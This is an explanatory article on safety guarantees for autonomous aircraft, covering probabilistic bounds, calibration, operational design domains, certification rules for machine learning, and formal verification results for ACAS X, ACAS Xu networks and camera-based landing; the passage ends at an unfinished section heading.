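# Probabilistic runtime guarantees for autonomous aircraft in conditions that cannot be fully modelled

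## What a safety guarantee for an autonomous aircraft says

The onboard systems of an autonomous aircraft choose and fly its manoeuvres without continuous control by a pilot. A safety guarantee is a claim that the aircraft will satisfy a precise requirement under stated conditions. Engineers have traditionally established these claims before flight, through proof, analysis and testing. A runtime guarantee is a bound that the aircraft's computers calculate or check during flight, also under stated assumptions. Researchers study runtime guarantees because no model made on the ground fully describes the wind, traffic, sensor faults and lighting that an aircraft will meet.

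A small uncrewed aircraft is on final approach, 40 seconds from touchdown, in a gusting crosswind. A camera locates the runway and a flight controller corrects for the wind. "It will land safely" could mean that the wheels will touch the runway somewhere, that the landing gear will survive, or that the aircraft will abandon the approach in time if a landing becomes impossible. Engineers replace the phrase with a property, a precise statement that the aircraft must satisfy. One possible property is that the wheels touch down between 100 and 400 metres past the start of the runway, within 5 metres of the centreline, at a descent rate below 2 metres per second. All figures in this example are illustrative. Anyone with a recording of the flight can check whether the landing satisfied the property. The NASA paper *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies* (Neogi,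 Young and Dill, 2022) lists the ability to specify such properties clearly first among its conditions for monitoring an aircraft in flight.

### The general form

A guarantee joins the property to a model and a set of assumptions. In its simplest form it reads: in model M, under assumptions A, property P holds. The probabilistic form is

Pr_M(P holds over time T | A) ≥ p

M is a mathematical description of the aircraft and its surroundings, including the equations of motion, the pattern of gusts and the camera's usual errors. A is the list of the engineers' assumptions, such as a working airspeed sensor and a dry runway. T is the period that the guarantee covers, and p is the lowest probability of success consistent with the guarantee. Even if the mathematics is correct, the aircraft can still miss the runway because gusts near the ground are sharper than M allows. Model error is the difference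 between the behaviour a model predicts and the behaviour of the real aircraft and its surroundings, and finding it requires measurements from outside the model.

A deterministic guarantee covers every case that M and A allow. For the approach, it might state that the aircraft satisfies the landing property for every sequence of gusts weaker than 8 metres per second. Natural wind has no such limit. A guarantee with a limit of 8 does not cover a gust of 9, but if engineers raise the limit to 25, they may find no controller that satisfies the property. A probabilistic guarantee replaces the limit with a probability distribution in which strong gusts are possible but rare. Its value then depends on how well the distribution describes those rare gusts, for which engineers have the fewest measurements.

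Guarantees also differ in how many situations they cover. A global guarantee covers every approach the aircraft may make in its approved conditions, while a local guarantee covers only a named property in the present situation, for a short time ahead. Suppose 99% of approaches take place in steady wind, where 0.1% violate the landing property, and the other 1% take place in strong gusts, where 5% violate it. The probability of a violation over all approaches is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.15%, so a global guarantee of 99.8% success is true. But an aircraft in strong gusts has only a 95% chance of satisfying the property, and a local guarantee would have to reflect that.

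Engineers can establish some local guarantees before take-off, for example by proving that the aircraft recovers from a particular gust at a particular height and storing the result on board. By the last 40 seconds of the flight, the aircraft has also recorded its own speed and position, several minutes of wind and the recent behaviour of its camera. Its computers can use these records to check whether A still holds or to calculate a new value of p. Neogi and colleagues list several certification problems for uncrewed aircraft that engineers may only be able to address during flight, including unanticipated interactions with other vehicles and untested system modes. A calculation made in flight must finish while there is still time to act, and it can still rest on a faulty model.

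### Randomness, ignorance and confidence

A probability can reflect chance in the world or a lack of information about it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates these in Issue 02 of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (March 2024). Aleatory uncertainty is intrinsic randomness in the data, for example from sensor noise. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, for example when a system's training data leave out some of the conditions it must work in. Suitable new data reduce epistemic uncertainty, but some aleatory uncertainty always remains.

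A failure probability can reflect randomness, such as the effectively random timing of the next gust on approach, or ignorance, such as not knowing whether a gust model fitted at an inland airfield suits a coastal runway. Suppose computer X calculates a 2% failure probability from a well-tested description of the local wind. Computer Y also calculates 2%, but by giving equal weight to a mild wind pattern with no failures and a severe pattern with a 4% failure probability. A good wind report from the runway would leave X's figure near 2% but move Y's towards either 0 or 4%. The difference also matters to an operator with many aircraft, because if Y's severe pattern is the true one, every aircraft landing there that day faces a 4% risk instead of 2%.

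Confidence in an estimate is different from the probability being estimated. Suppose engineers fly 300 independent test approaches under the same conditions and record no failures. If the true failure probability were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or slightly under 5%. The engineers can then state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1%. The 95% means that if they repeated the whole test campaign many times, at least 95% of the bounds they calculated this way would be correct. Both numbers are valid only if the test approaches were representative of the one now under way.

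### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 10% probability happen about one time in ten. Formally, Pr(event | stated probability = q) = q for every value q that the system states. Engineers check this by grouping cases in which the system stated roughly the same probability and counting how often the event happened. Among 400 cases with a stated probability of 10%, they would expect about 40 events, and a count between 28 and 52 would be unremarkable if the cases were independent.

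Calibration alone does not make a probability useful. If the onboard system outputs 0.15% for every approach in the earlier mixture of steady and gusty approaches, it is almost perfectly calibrated overall, but its figure is more than thirty times too low in strong gusts. A runtime probability therefore needs to be higher in dangerous situations than in ordinary ones, as well as match the overall frequency. Engineers need to check it separately in the conditions that matter, such as strong crosswinds or low sun.

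The check also needs events to count, so engineers can test a claim of 10%, or even 1%, against recorded or simulated approaches, but not a claim of one in a billion. This is a reason for runtime methods to concentrate on fairly common precursors, such as leaving the approach corridor, and for a separate analysis to cover the step from precursor to accident. Good calibration on past data may not carry over to the next flight if there is distribution shift, a change between the conditions that produced the data and those met in flight.

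### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers design a system and an authority approves it. For the landing aircraft, it might include daylight, visibility above 5 kilometres, crosswind below 10 metres per second and runways with standard markings. Many of the assumptions in A come from the ODD, which also defines the population of cases that a global guarantee averages over.

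EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system should work, and reserves "operational design domain" for the more detailed conditions that apply to the machine-learning part. For the camera function, those details could include the angle of the sun, dirt on the lens and the contrast of the runway markings. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, offers a tabular language for defining both domains because EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to do so.

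EASA expects designers to monitor whether incoming data lie outside either domain, and to provide a safe response if they do. The check can be easy for a few simple measurements, such as wind speed and height. It is much harder for images, because no short list of limits captures every way two pictures of a runway can differ. An approach can also satisfy every listed limit but combine conditions in a way that appears nowhere in the training data, so being within the ODD is weaker evidence than it may seem.

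### What aviation demands

Aviation authorities set failure targets according to the severity of the consequences. Neogi and colleagues define a hazard as a state that will lead to an accident if it coincides with particular worst-case surroundings. In their scheme, risk depends on the hazard's severity and likelihood, the chance that it leads to an accident, and how long the exposure lasts. A 5% chance of landing outside the chosen touchdown zone is therefore different from a 5% chance of a crash, since landing 20 metres past the zone on a long runway may do no harm.

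American and European guidance on system safety for large transport aircraft uses the following scale. The right-hand column gives the usual development assurance level, which sets how strictly a manufacturer must develop and check the software and electronics involved.

| Severity of the failure condition | Typical consequence | Highest average probability per flight hour | Usual assurance level |
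|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10,000,000 | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, or possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | 1 in 1,000, as a reference value | D |

The one-in-a-billion target does not apply to all aircraft. In its guidance, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has allowed a target of one in a million for catastrophic failures of the simplest single-engine aeroplanes. For drones, the acceptable figure depends heavily on the aircraft's size and on who is underneath it. Neogi and colleagues point out that existing standards concentrate on passengers and crew, and that authorities must extend them to people on the ground who have no part in the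 flight. Targets for winged electric aircraft that take off vertically are also unsettled in the United States. The FAA expected to publish its policy on them by the end of 2025, then moved the date to mid-2026, according to The Air Current.

All of these targets are averages over many flight hours, so they belong with global guarantees. A runtime statement of a 2% risk over the next 20 seconds concerns one aircraft at one moment. To compare the two, an engineer needs to know how often such moments arise, how often the event leads to an accident, and how often the aircraft escapes by taking another action.

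Development assurance adds evidence about how the software was written and tested. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, which European documents call ED-12C, developers write requirements, trace them to the code, test the code and show that the tests exercised its structure. Level A requires the most evidence and independent checking. The standard assigns no failure rate to any level, so Level A does not mean that the software fails once in a billion hours. Engineers can estimate the rates at which electronic parts wear out, but a software error is present from the day someone writes it and takes effect whenever the right inputs arrive. The assurance process aims to find and remove such errors, and the safety assessment relies on that process without assigning the software a failure rate.

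### Why learned functions fit badly

The camera function on the landing aircraft is probably a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights adjusted during training to fit examples. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) explains where this conflicts with development assurance. The intended behaviour comes from examples instead of written requirements, and an auditor can't trace a requirement to a particular weight. Coverage measures also lose their value. In ordinary software, they reveal which branches of the code the tests have missed, but every input to a network exercises all its neurons to some degree, so a single test can produce 100% coverage. A network does respond consistently to similar inputs, but it is difficult to show that its responses are right for inputs that nobody tried.

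EASA's answer is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to the training data and the learning process. Its purpose is to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in learning, and that the result performs well on new data and under disturbance. Where the safety assessment needs a number, EASA also wants performance measurements to yield a conservative estimate of how often the learned function fails. One approach starts with the error on the data used in development, E_in, and adds a bound on the generalisation gap, the amount by which the error may grow on new data:

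E_out ≤ E_in + generalisation gap

Suppose the camera function misplaces the runway by more than 10 metres in 0.1% of the development images, and the bound on the gap is 0.2%. Engineers would add the two and use 0.3% in the safety assessment. EASA cautions that these errors are averages. An average over the whole ODD can hide a cluster of failures at sunset, so EASA also asks developers to look for regions of the ODD where large errors are concentrated.

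The failure rate per flight hour depends on when image errors occur as well as how many there are. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so an error rate of 0.3% means about 108 bad images. A filter that combines successive images may remove nearly all of them if they occur singly, but it may accept a wrong position if low sun causes 108 in a row during one landing. Adding a second camera function helps only if it fails at different times from the first, and EASA tells applicants to check for this when they rely on redundancy.

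Regulators and standards organisations do not agree on what a probability for a learned function should mean. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that connecting it to safety analysis is difficult and needs more research. SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting a joint standard for machine learning in aviation. Their slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), treat the deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA worries the draft standard concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished product. The FAA wants evidence about the deployed model, including its expected error, a statistical level of confidence and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. The quantities in a probabilistic guarantee fit most obviously into the FAA's approach, although its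 measurements are still averages made before flight.

### Where the rules stand

In October 2026 the rules are still incomplete, and most of the material concerns systems that work with a person. EASA sorts applications by the role of the human. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems can act automatically while a person keeps full oversight. At Level 3 the system decides and acts, with a person supervising remotely or nobody involved. An uncrewed aircraft that lands itself by camera would normally belong to Level 3, which Issue 02 of the concept paper does not cover. Issue 02 also excludes, for now, learned components that contain items at assurance levels A or B.

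EASA published the first text from its formal rulemaking on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, a news report from September 2026. Public comments closed in March, and EASA had not yet responded to them at the time of that report. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to individual fields of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, EASA explains that it is initially limiting the criticality of AI systems and excluding learning during operation. Developers may retrain a system on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

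EASA's guidance first covers Level 3 in Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, dated 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The new issue also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. EASA accepted comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Its subject is closer to the uncrewed landing than anything in the earlier issue, but it is only proposed guidance and is not binding.

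The joint standard from SAE International (ARP6983) and EUROCAE (ED-324) has not been published. EUROCAE once listed a target of 31 December 2025, and the slides of August 2025 gave June 2026. EUROCAE's current working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The draft described in the slides covers both crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only up to level C, and only for models that developers train offline on labelled examples and do not change in service. SAE International and EUROCAE plan to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in a second issue.

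The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before it writes general requirements. Its 2024 roadmap, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after approval, from "learning" systems, which continue to change, and it limits initial approvals to learned systems. An applicant negotiates the evidence with the FAA through an issue paper, which records how a particular project will comply with existing rules. Collins Aerospace used this route for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to a pilot. The company supplied the network's design and ODD, an account of the training data and process, and test results, and the FAA approved the resulting method of compliance. Cofer works for Collins, so the paper's favourable view of the project is not fully independent. The function is also an easy case, because it is level D and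 the pilot can ignore its advice.

The US does not appear close to issuing more general requirements. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no draft policies. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US research report from June 2026, recommends developing new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

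If an error in the learned camera function of the aircraft in the gusts could by itself cause a catastrophe, the function would need level A, which is beyond both EASA's initial limit and the scope of the draft standard. A developer would have to design the system so that conventional, more rigorously assured components keep such an error from causing a catastrophe. One way to do this is runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches control from an unproven function to a trusted one when safety is threatened.

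## What can be proved before flight

Runtime assurance needs a trusted function, and a mathematical proof is the strongest evidence engineers can obtain for one before flight. A proof covers every case its model allows, including cases nobody thought to test. Ghorbal, Jeannin and colleagues point out in *Hybrid Theorem Proving of Aerospace Systems* that a system with only seven variables, each with 1,000 possible values, has 10²¹ combinations to test. A continuous variable such as height has infinitely many values, so testing cannot cover them all.

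Engineers mainly use two techniques, model checking and theorem proving. In model checking, a program explores every state that a finite model can reach. In theorem proving, a person and a program derive the property from the model by rules of logic, which works even if the model has infinitely many states. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers on robots and autonomous vehicles and found model checking in 130 and theorem proving in 18. Only 31 dealt with a component based on machine learning or similar methods.

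### Collision avoidance as a hybrid system

An aircraft moves continuously, but its pilot or computer changes course through separate decisions. A model that contains both is a hybrid system. Ghorbal and colleagues write such models as hybrid programs, which combine differential equations with ordinary program instructions. Their model of two aircraft at the same height has the form

(choose a turn rate; check it; fly)*

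The turn rate can be any number, so the model assumes nothing about how the pilot decides. The check discards unsafe choices. During "fly", both aircraft follow their equations of motion, and the star means the cycle can repeat any number of times.

To avoid calculating every possible flight path, Ghorbal and colleagues look for invariants, which are quantities that stay constant as the aircraft move. Put the protected aircraft at the origin, heading along the x-axis, with the other aircraft (the intruder) at position (x, y). If both fly straight, at speeds v₁ and v₂ and with an angle θ between their headings, then

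I = (v₂ sin θ) x − (v₂ cos θ − v₁) y

never changes. The intruder's relative path is therefore a straight line, and its closest distance to the protected aircraft is at least |I| divided by the relative speed. Suppose both fly at 100 metres per second on perpendicular courses, and the intruder starts 5,000 metres ahead and 4,000 metres to the right, heading left. They will pass about 707 metres apart. This one calculation covers the whole encounter, but only in a world without wind or sensor noise, which the case study leaves out.

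ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that the FAA developed, is harder to verify. It tracks nearby aircraft and issues instructions, called advisories, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". These are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically. ACAS X chooses its advisories from a precomputed table with more than 29 million regions in five dimensions, too many to verify directly. In *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) instead prove which advisories are safe in which situations, and call the result a safe region.

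Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, and one receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model assumes an upward acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. Once the aircraft has reached the required climb rate, it has gained at least

25t − 25² / (2 × 8) feet after t seconds

It gains the necessary 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds. If the aircraft are closing at 800 feet per second, the advisory is safe if they start at least roughly 5,000 feet apart. The formula does not allow for reaction time. The paper's list of advisories gives this one a 5-second delay, during which the aircraft would close another 4,000 feet.

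Earlier proofs for ACAS X assumed that the intruder would fly in a straight line at constant speed. Cleaveland and colleagues replace this assumption with a hybrid game, a hybrid system in which two players make independent decisions. The protected aircraft wins if it avoids a near collision whatever the intruder does within set limits. In the model of vertical manoeuvres, the protected aircraft must choose an acceleration and keep to it, while the intruder can change its own any number of times. This order of play is deliberately unfavourable to the protected aircraft because ACAS X measures an intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration.

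The winning strategy is for the protected aircraft to accelerate at a + c, where a is the acceleration the advisory requires and c is the intruder's maximum acceleration. Even if the intruder climbs after it as hard as possible, the relative acceleration is still a, so the safe region from the simpler case still applies. The protected aircraft must be able to accelerate at a + c, which is three eighths of gravity when a is a quarter and c is an eighth.

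In a separate model, the intruder can vary its closing speed between zero and a known maximum, but it can't turn around and chase the aircraft. The advisory must be safe at every speed in that range. None of the seven models in the paper allows the intruder to manoeuvre both horizontally and vertically in the same encounter.

The simpler models also require an advisory to remain safe forever, which would force ACAS X to give strong warnings so early and so often that pilots might start to ignore them. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore define an advisory as "safeable" if it is safe for a short time and a later advisory can keep the aircraft safe after that. A mild instruction not to descend can qualify if there will still be time to order a climb. The proof for this case, with an intruder that manoeuvres vertically, took 2,782 steps, compared with 163 for the simplest model.

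All seven theorems concern the safe regions. Showing that the ACAS X table always selects an advisory from inside one would require a separate comparison. The theorems also assume exact positions and speeds, and they prove only that a winning strategy exists, so they do not cover a pilot who climbs too gently. The simplest model of a vertically manoeuvring intruder limits acceleration but not vertical speed, so it does not describe a real aircraft that has reached its maximum climb rate.

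### Planning a flight without conflicts

Collision avoidance is a last resort, and a flight planner can remove a conflict much earlier if it knows where the other aircraft will be. Paul, Cruz and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Safety-Critical Aerospace Systems*, describe an algorithm called "solve" that does this for aircraft sharing an airspace without a central controller. The aircraft that already have permission to fly there are called owners, and their flight plans do not conflict. A newcomer chooses its waypoints, then uses solve to find a ground speed for each segment so that it stays clear of all the owners.

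The algorithm places a cylinder around each aircraft. Two plans conflict if, at any moment, the aircraft are less than D apart horizontally and less than H apart vertically. To check this, `solve` divides time at every waypoint of either plan. Between divisions, both aircraft hold a constant ground speed, so their relative motion is easy to calculate.

For example, an owner might fly 1,200 metres to a crossing point at 30 metres per second while a newcomer approaches on a perpendicular course from the same distance and height. If the newcomer also flew at 30 metres per second, the two would arrive together. At 20 metres per second, it would arrive 20 seconds after the owner, and they would never be closer than about 333 metres. If D is 300 metres, solve can accept 20 metres per second for this segment. It must then repeat the check for the other owners and segments.

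Paul and colleagues proved two theorems about the algorithm using the proof assistant Athena. According to the safety theorem, if solve returns a speed for every segment, the owners can add the new plan to their own without creating a conflict. According to the completeness theorem, if solve can't complete the list of speeds, no valid assignment exists. The completeness theorem matters because an algorithm that rejected every newcomer would also satisfy the safety theorem. But it covers only the waypoints the newcomer chose and the ground speeds it considered, so another route or height might still work.

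Both theorems assume that the newcomer knows every relevant flight plan and that all the aircraft fly as planned. If the owner in the example started 20 seconds late, it would meet the newcomer at the crossing point, even though solve had worked correctly. Wind could have the same effect by lowering the owner's ground speed, and the calculation would omit any aircraft that had not shared its plan.

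Two newcomers that apply together can also have conflicting plans, since each checks its plan against the owners but not against the other. The owners must therefore accept one at a time and pass on the updated list. Paul and colleagues use an existing agreement protocol, Synod, to make this decision, and prove that it will eventually reach one if enough aircraft are working and the necessary messages arrive. The theorems about solve apply to its specification, so a programmer can still make an error when turning that specification into code.

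### Bounding what a neural network can output

ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft, and it gives horizontal advisories. Its original table was so large that researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space. Each network takes five inputs and scores five possible advisories, from a strong left turn to a strong right turn. The inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. The aircraft's computer selects a network according to the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

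An input-output property describes a single use of a network. For example, if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the protected aircraft, the network must output a command to turn. Testing can confirm this for individual distances and speeds, but verification must cover every value in a range.

The networks consist mostly of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If the sign of each neuron's input is known, the network can be treated as a set of linear equations. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of signs, too many to check one by one. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University introduced Reluplex, which extended a standard method for linear equations and inequalities to handle these neurons. It split a neuron into its two cases only when necessary, which made proofs about the ACAS Xu networks practical.

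Many newer tools calculate a range for each neuron, then use these ranges to bound the output. The bounds always contain the true output but are often too wide. Suppose two neurons both output x, where x lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a tool that considers each neuron's range separately gets a range from −1 to 1. If it splits the inputs in half, it gets −0.5 to 0.5 for each half. It can keep splitting until it proves the property, finds an input that violates it or runs out of time.

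*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest between such tools. The 2025 competition included the following networks.

| Task | Parameters in each network | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 5 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 |
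| Image classification with a small vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Taxiing an aircraft by camera, with an image generator | 203,000 | 4 |
| Image classification with TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Image classification with VGGNet16 | 138 million | About 150,000 |

The organisers set problems on networks of these sizes, but the tools did not necessarily solve every problem. Size is also a poor guide to how much a proof establishes. The properties for VGGNet16 concern small changes to particular pictures, in some cases to a single pixel, whereas an ACAS Xu property can cover a wide range of encounters. The designers of the vision transformers reduced their size to make verification feasible, and these networks classify only about 60% of undisturbed pictures correctly.

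The tools can make mistakes too. In the competition, they lost 150 points for a wrong answer and earned 10 for a correct one. Bak and Tran (2022) note in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that rounding errors in computer arithmetic can invalidate the results of some verification methods.

### From the network's output to the aircraft's path

A network can satisfy all its input-output properties and still guide an aircraft into a collision. It issues a new advisory every second, and each turn changes the next set of inputs, so a series of reasonable advisories may not produce a safe path. A closed-loop proof includes this cycle, usually through reachability analysis, which calculates all the states the aircraft could reach from a set of starting states. If none of these states is a collision, the system is safe in the model. A program often has to use a larger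 set that is easier to calculate, so an apparent collision may be a false alarm.

Bak and Tran worked backwards from all the near collisions, which they divided into 1,267,200 groups by the aircraft's relative position, speeds, heading and previous advisory. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and checked whether the networks would have output the turn advisory that led there. They repeated this until no earlier state remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. A sequence of states that reached this distance was a complete route from a normal encounter to a near collision.

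Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks, to make the calculation finite. They also assumed easy conditions for the system, in which the intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the protected aircraft obeyed each advisory immediately. Even so, the search usually found a near collision in less than a minute. When they replayed these cases with the original networks, without rounding, the near collisions still occurred.

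In one case, the protected aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into danger. In another, the advisory changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These two angles describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

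This result concerns an early prototype and is only weak evidence about the safety of later versions of ACAS Xu, but it shows how a low average risk can hide dangerous encounters. Earlier simulations of the system, with sensor and control errors, had put the probability of a near collision at about 1 in 10,000. Bak and Tran also ran 150 million simulations of encounters at equal height. In the unsafe ones, the protected aircraft never flew faster than about 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a near collision at almost 882 feet per second.

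They did prove safety for a protected aircraft flying between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. Even 1,000 feet per second is nearly 600 knots, much faster than a small drone flies. The proof also applies only to the version with rounded inputs, so an operator relying on it would have to fly that version. At slightly lower speeds, between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the search again found a near collision when the original networks were used.

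A safe-or-unsafe answer gives no idea of how likely a near collision is. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, calculate an upper bound on its probability for networks that give vertical advisories, loosely based on ACAS X. They divide the possible situations into cells and use a verification tool to find every advisory that a network could issue somewhere in each cell. They then calculate

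P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ T(c′ | c, a) P(c′)

P(c) is the bound for cell c, A(c) is the set of possible advisories there, and T is the probability of moving to cell c′ one second later. P(c) is 1 for cells that contain a near collision. As a simplified example, suppose that two advisories are possible in a cell. After "climb", the aircraft has a 50% chance of entering a cell with a 1% collision probability, a 30% chance of entering one with no risk and a 20% chance of entering one with a 10% probability, which gives a total of 2.5%. If the same calculation gives 4% for "no action needed", the bound for the cell is the larger figure, 4%, even if the network outputs that advisory in only a small part of the cell.

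The bound is only as good as T. Katz and colleagues allow for some human error, with a pilot who responds late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time after an alert. Their model of the intruder is less realistic. Each second, the intruder is equally likely to accelerate upwards at an eighth of gravity, accelerate downwards at the same rate or do neither, whatever it did before. It therefore has only a 1 in 243 chance of accelerating upwards for five successive seconds, although a pilot who decides to climb may do exactly that. Cleaveland and colleagues' game covers such a manoeuvre without requiring a probability for it, but provides no estimate of risk if the intruder exceeds its assumed limits.

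### Landing by camera

Katz and colleagues warn that their method will not scale well to controllers that take images as input, because the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Landing by camera also leaves engineers with no obvious range of inputs to verify, since no short list of limits describes every picture of a runway.

Sayan Mitra and colleagues at the University of Illinois developed perception contracts, which limit the error in the position that the camera system calculates from the images, without describing the images themselves. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with an inaccurate speedometer. A driver who knows that the speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour can obey the speed limit by keeping the needle 5 below the limit.

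Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define the contract as a map M from each true state of the aircraft to a set of permitted estimates. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- Conformance: for every state and every lighting condition under consideration, the camera system's estimate lies in the permitted set.
- Correctness: the aircraft satisfies the property even if each estimate is the worst one in the permitted set.

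For the landing aircraft in the earlier example, suppose the contract allows the estimated position to be wrong by up to 3 metres sideways near touchdown, and the controller can keep that estimate within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The true position is then within 4.5 metres of the centreline, inside the 5-metre limit. If low sun increases the possible error to 4 metres, the total becomes 5.5 metres, which exceeds the limit, so the proof no longer holds.

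The correctness condition is a matter for reachability analysis, because it involves only the equations of motion and a bounded error. Conformance is harder to prove. The image-processing software in the landing system that Li and colleagues studied is, in their judgement, well beyond the capabilities of neural-network verification tools. They measure it instead. They collect estimates for known positions under varied lighting, fit a typical estimate for each position and choose a radius large enough to contain nearly all the errors. If a fraction p̂ of n random samples satisfies the contract, then with confidence 1 − δ the true fraction p satisfies

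p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

This requires about 15,000 samples for a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence. The inequality applies only if engineers fixed the contract before drawing the samples. Li and colleagues' algorithm fits the contract to the same samples, so a fresh set would give better evidence.

The resulting percentage is also weaker than what the theorem requires, which is that every estimate satisfy the contract. If 99% of 15,000 samples satisfy it, the formula supports a figure of 98%. At ten images a second, the camera takes 400 images in the last 40 seconds of an approach, and 2% of these is eight. The aircraft may well land safely despite eight estimates that violate the contract, but the proof does not cover an approach with even one. Mitra told Quanta Magazine that this part of the guarantee is statistical.

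Li and colleagues applied the method to an aircraft that begins its approach 2,300 metres from touchdown. If a contract is too loose to prove a safe landing, their algorithm narrows the range of conditions and fits a new contract. It repeats this until it finds either a range in which the proof works or a case in which the landing fails. To guarantee that the search ends, they assume that the contract approaches the camera system's actual estimates as the range shrinks. The search identified lighting conditions that allow a safe touchdown and others, such as a sun low on the horizon, that may not. In January 2024, Quanta Magazine reported that Boeing planned to test the approach on an experimental aircraft later that year.

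Another option is to replace the camera with a second neural network that generates images, as in the taxiing problem from the 2025 verification competition. Kaulen and colleagues describe a generator that receives the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. It produces an image, which the taxiing network uses to steer. Engineers can join the two networks into one that has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. This combined network is small enough for existing tools to check whether its steering stays close to that of a simpler linear model.

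The proof covers every image that the generator can produce within the chosen limits, but not a wet taxiway or a damaged marking that the generator never reproduces. Engineers cannot tell from the proof which conditions are missing. A perception contract fitted to real images would be less prone to such gaps, although it would still depend on where and when the images were taken.

The table compares one result of each kind. Its last column lists changes that would make the proof no longer apply, although the aircraft might still be safe. Whether an aircraft can detect such changes in flight is a separate question.

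| Proof | Property | Model | Main assumptions | What would void the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe regions for ACAS X (Cleaveland and colleagues) | The aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically | A game between two aircraft with continuous motion and separate decisions | The advisory lies in the safe region, the intruder keeps to its limits, and the protected aircraft can accelerate harder | A more agile intruder, a late response or an advisory from outside the region |
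| The "solve" planner (Paul and colleagues) | The new flight plan conflicts with no accepted plan | Flight segments at constant ground speed | The newcomer knows all the plans, and every aircraft follows its own | A delay, an unexpected wind or an aircraft with no shared plan |
| Closed-loop ACAS Xu networks (Bak and Tran) | No near collision at any of the one-second checks | Neural networks with rounded inputs and ideal turns | Perfect sensors, immediate turns, a straight-flying intruder and an own speed of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second | A lower speed, a turning intruder, sensor error or use of the networks without rounding |
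| Perception contract for landing (Li and colleagues) | The aircraft stays within the required approach path to touchdown | Equations of motion with a bounded error in estimated position | Every estimate satisfies the contract, and the lighting stays within the range studied | A larger position error or lighting outside that range |

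## Why proofs and testing stop being enough

Engineers have proved safety for two aircraft in an encounter, for networks with five inputs and for one landing system in a limited range of lighting. Nobody has done so for a whole autonomous flight through real weather and traffic. The usual explanation, that such a system is too complex, covers four separate problems, and a faster computer helps with only some of them. Some questions have no algorithm that answers every case, and others have one that would take millions of years to run. A calculation can also finish but give a bound too loose to use. Finally, engineers have no adequate model of much of what an aircraft meets.

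### Questions that no algorithm can always answer

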